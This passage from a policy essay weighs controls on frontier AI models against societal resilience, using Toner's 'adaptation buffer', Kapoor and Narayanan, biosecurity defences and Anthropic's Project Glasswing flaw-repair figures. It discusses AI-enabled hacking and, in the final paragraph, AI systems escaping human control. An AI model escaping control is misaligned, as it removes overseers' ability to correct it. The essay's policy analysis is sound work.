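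Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of this reasoning but rejects the conclusion. Training the best model costs more every year, so governments can hope to keep track of the few groups that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so a government that wanted to restrict that ability forever would have to watch more and more people.

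She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough to build one and every landowner was a suspect. Epoch AI's research supports her on the trend. It found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer chips matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, governments and companies can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. To prepare for hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. She also supports limited controls that lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping new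 frontier models private. She admits the buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances very quickly or a new technique suddenly makes hacking much easier with models people already have.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for deciding how to use that time. They compare controls on AI to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to adjusting to a warmer climate. They divide adaptation measures into three kinds, according to where each interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes people less able or less willing to attempt an attack, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage from successful attacks.

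If somebody used a leaked model to attack a water company, for example, a credible threat of arrest would count as avoidance, updated software as defence, and a plan for operating the pumps by hand as remedy. The plan for manual operation is especially useful when weights have leaked without anyone noticing, because hand-operated pumps work however good the attacker's model is. Bernardi and colleagues do not judge how well particular measures would work, so their framework is better for finding gaps in a plan than for deciding where to spend money.

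Kapoor and Narayanan make the strongest case for resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They consider strict nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, that barrier would fail and society would have no other defenses ready. They also object that such controls burden companies and users who have attacked nobody, often before there is clear evidence of harm.

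Their main historical example is the internet, which created new kinds of attack. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing code automatically and improving browsers and operating systems, while computers remained freely available. Tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them.

This history is encouraging, but the comparison has limits. Many of the older tools find an input that crashes a program and leave a person to work out how to exploit it. Mythos can work that out by itself in hours. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier changes were painful too, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Resilience also requires the government to pass laws, provide money and coordinate its agencies, all of which Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States does poorly. Resilience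 could therefore fail for lack of effort, while controls on a few companies are easier to impose.

Toner's argument is persuasive against trying to restrict an ability forever but gives little reason to oppose a short delay, which she wants herself. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to hold back new abilities for a year or two to give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The disagreement is over how far governments should go after the first few months, when enforcement has to reach many more people.

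### Defences that take years

A short delay helps least against biological weapons. If it took two years to protect half of the people still at risk, 89% would remain unprotected after four months, as in the last row of the table. Even this is too optimistic for a vaccine, which protects nobody while researchers are still developing and testing it. Factories then have to produce enough for millions of people.

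Because such defences are so slow, Amodei warned in his July statement that attackers may have the advantage in biology. Giving everybody the same model would not remove that advantage, because scientists would still need time for clinical trials and manufacturing.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs more than information. Making a pathogen requires buying materials, using specialised equipment and learning practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can make these steps harder now by screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively and tracking access to dangerous materials. They could also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report any gaps they find. Such measures would also work against attackers who had never used AI.

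Amodei's warning is strongest for vaccines and treatments, but Kapoor and Narayanan are right that some other defences could be ready sooner. DNA companies, for example, can start screening orders without a clinical trial. But screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Because a single successful attack might kill a great many people, the case for long-lasting controls is stronger for biological abilities than for most hacking abilities, though Toner's point about falling costs still applies.

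Defenders can also start earlier. Toner notes that AI companies have begun to test how much their models help people to make biological weapons, and she thought that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. If such tests gave a year's warning before a dangerous model appeared, and an open equivalent followed four months later, defenders would have 16 months. On the two-year schedule, the unprotected share would fall from 89% to 63%, which is still high. The four-month lag may not hold for biology, however. AISI warns that its results on hacking are not evidence about other abilities, and the lag might be longer if developers removed dangerous biology from their training data.

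### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use the delay through Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. At the launch, Anthropic said it hoped to put the model's hacking ability to defensive use before similar abilities spread to less careful actors. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

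*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, states that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. It does not say how many they have fixed, partly because describing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. One exception is Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

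More is known about open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked | 530 |
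| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives a figure of 6% for flaws of every severity, or 97 out of 1,596. Neither percentage measures how many users have installed the fixes, and a fix protects only those who have.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic replies that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, that it had probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. These explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to fix. That is hard to reconcile with the 14% fixed unless most reports were very recent or the average counts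 only flaws already fixed.

Schneier goes too far in denying that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. AISI tested the model independently and found one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, though GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump. But he is right that outsiders cannot judge the programme's success without better data on repairs.

Fixing flaws was evidently slower than finding them. By comparison, customers of a separate Anthropic product had used the less capable Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to companies repairing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. More repair staff might have protected more people than a better model.

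The budget favoured finding flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that $2.5 million of the donations went to two open-source security programmes and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners could also use the credits to write fixes, but a volunteer who already has a backlog of bug reports may need a paid colleague more than further reports. Anthropic sets the price of its own model, so the credits probably cost it less than $100 million to provide.

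Limiting access also disadvantaged other people. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) observe in *Beyond Glasswing* that it delays a model's benefits, makes the developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with the best tools and those without.

The first partners were mostly large American companies. Few came from power, water or healthcare, where an attack could endanger lives. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from these industries, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months.

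Access alone would not have helped many of those left out. A hospital with two computer technicians cannot spare them to investigate hundreds of possible flaws, and a mistaken repair might stop equipment that patients depend on. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, starting with services such as water and power and with software that many industries share. National laboratories could then test defensive tools on simulations of real systems, and governments could send engineers to install them. They cite an American health agency's programme, worth more than $40 million, that builds tools to find and fix flaws in hospitals.

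### When controls and resilience conflict

Controls and resilience depend on each other, up to a point. Glasswing's partners could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model only because the weights stayed secret. If somebody had published them in April, attackers could have searched the same software while thousands of flaws were still open. A delay also achieves little if nobody uses it to repair anything. Ee and Kraprayoon compare such a delay to China's zero-Covid policy. The policy kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people received effective vaccines in that time, and a wave of deaths followed when it ended.

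Controls and repairs can compete for money and skilled people. In the original example, an extra month of secrecy would reduce the exposed share from 25% to 18%. Defenders could achieve the same reduction by fixing half of the remaining systems every seven weeks instead of every two months. If enforcing controls for another month would cost a government much more than speeding up repairs, it should pay for the faster repairs. The answer could be different for biology, where money may not make a vaccine arrive much sooner.

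The conflict is sharper when controls keep useful models away from defenders. Safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack, and the company finished the work with an open-weight model. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as criminal gangs can.

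Both claims are believable, since Hugging Face has far more expertise than most hospitals. A rule restricting dangerous open-weight models would help the hospital only if the hospital, or the firm that protects it, also got reliable access to something as good. Without that access, the rule would protect some defenders by taking away models that others need.

Controls also become more burdensome as the ability they restrict gets cheaper to reproduce. Guarding one developer's servers for four months mainly burdens that developer, but keeping the same ability out of circulation for five years might mean licensing many more companies and banning some open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict researchers from moving between countries. That is a fair question, and supporters could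 partly answer it by setting a fixed end date for a control.

Resilience cannot replace security for every kind of theft. Repairing hospital software would not stop a rival government from using a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Toner limits her argument to terrorists and others who would misuse a fixed level of ability, and she is more favourable to controls that affect who can build the most advanced models. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system that had escaped human control. The risks from rival governments and escaped AI systems would still give developers strong reasons to protect their newest weights, even if every hospital had installed its updates.
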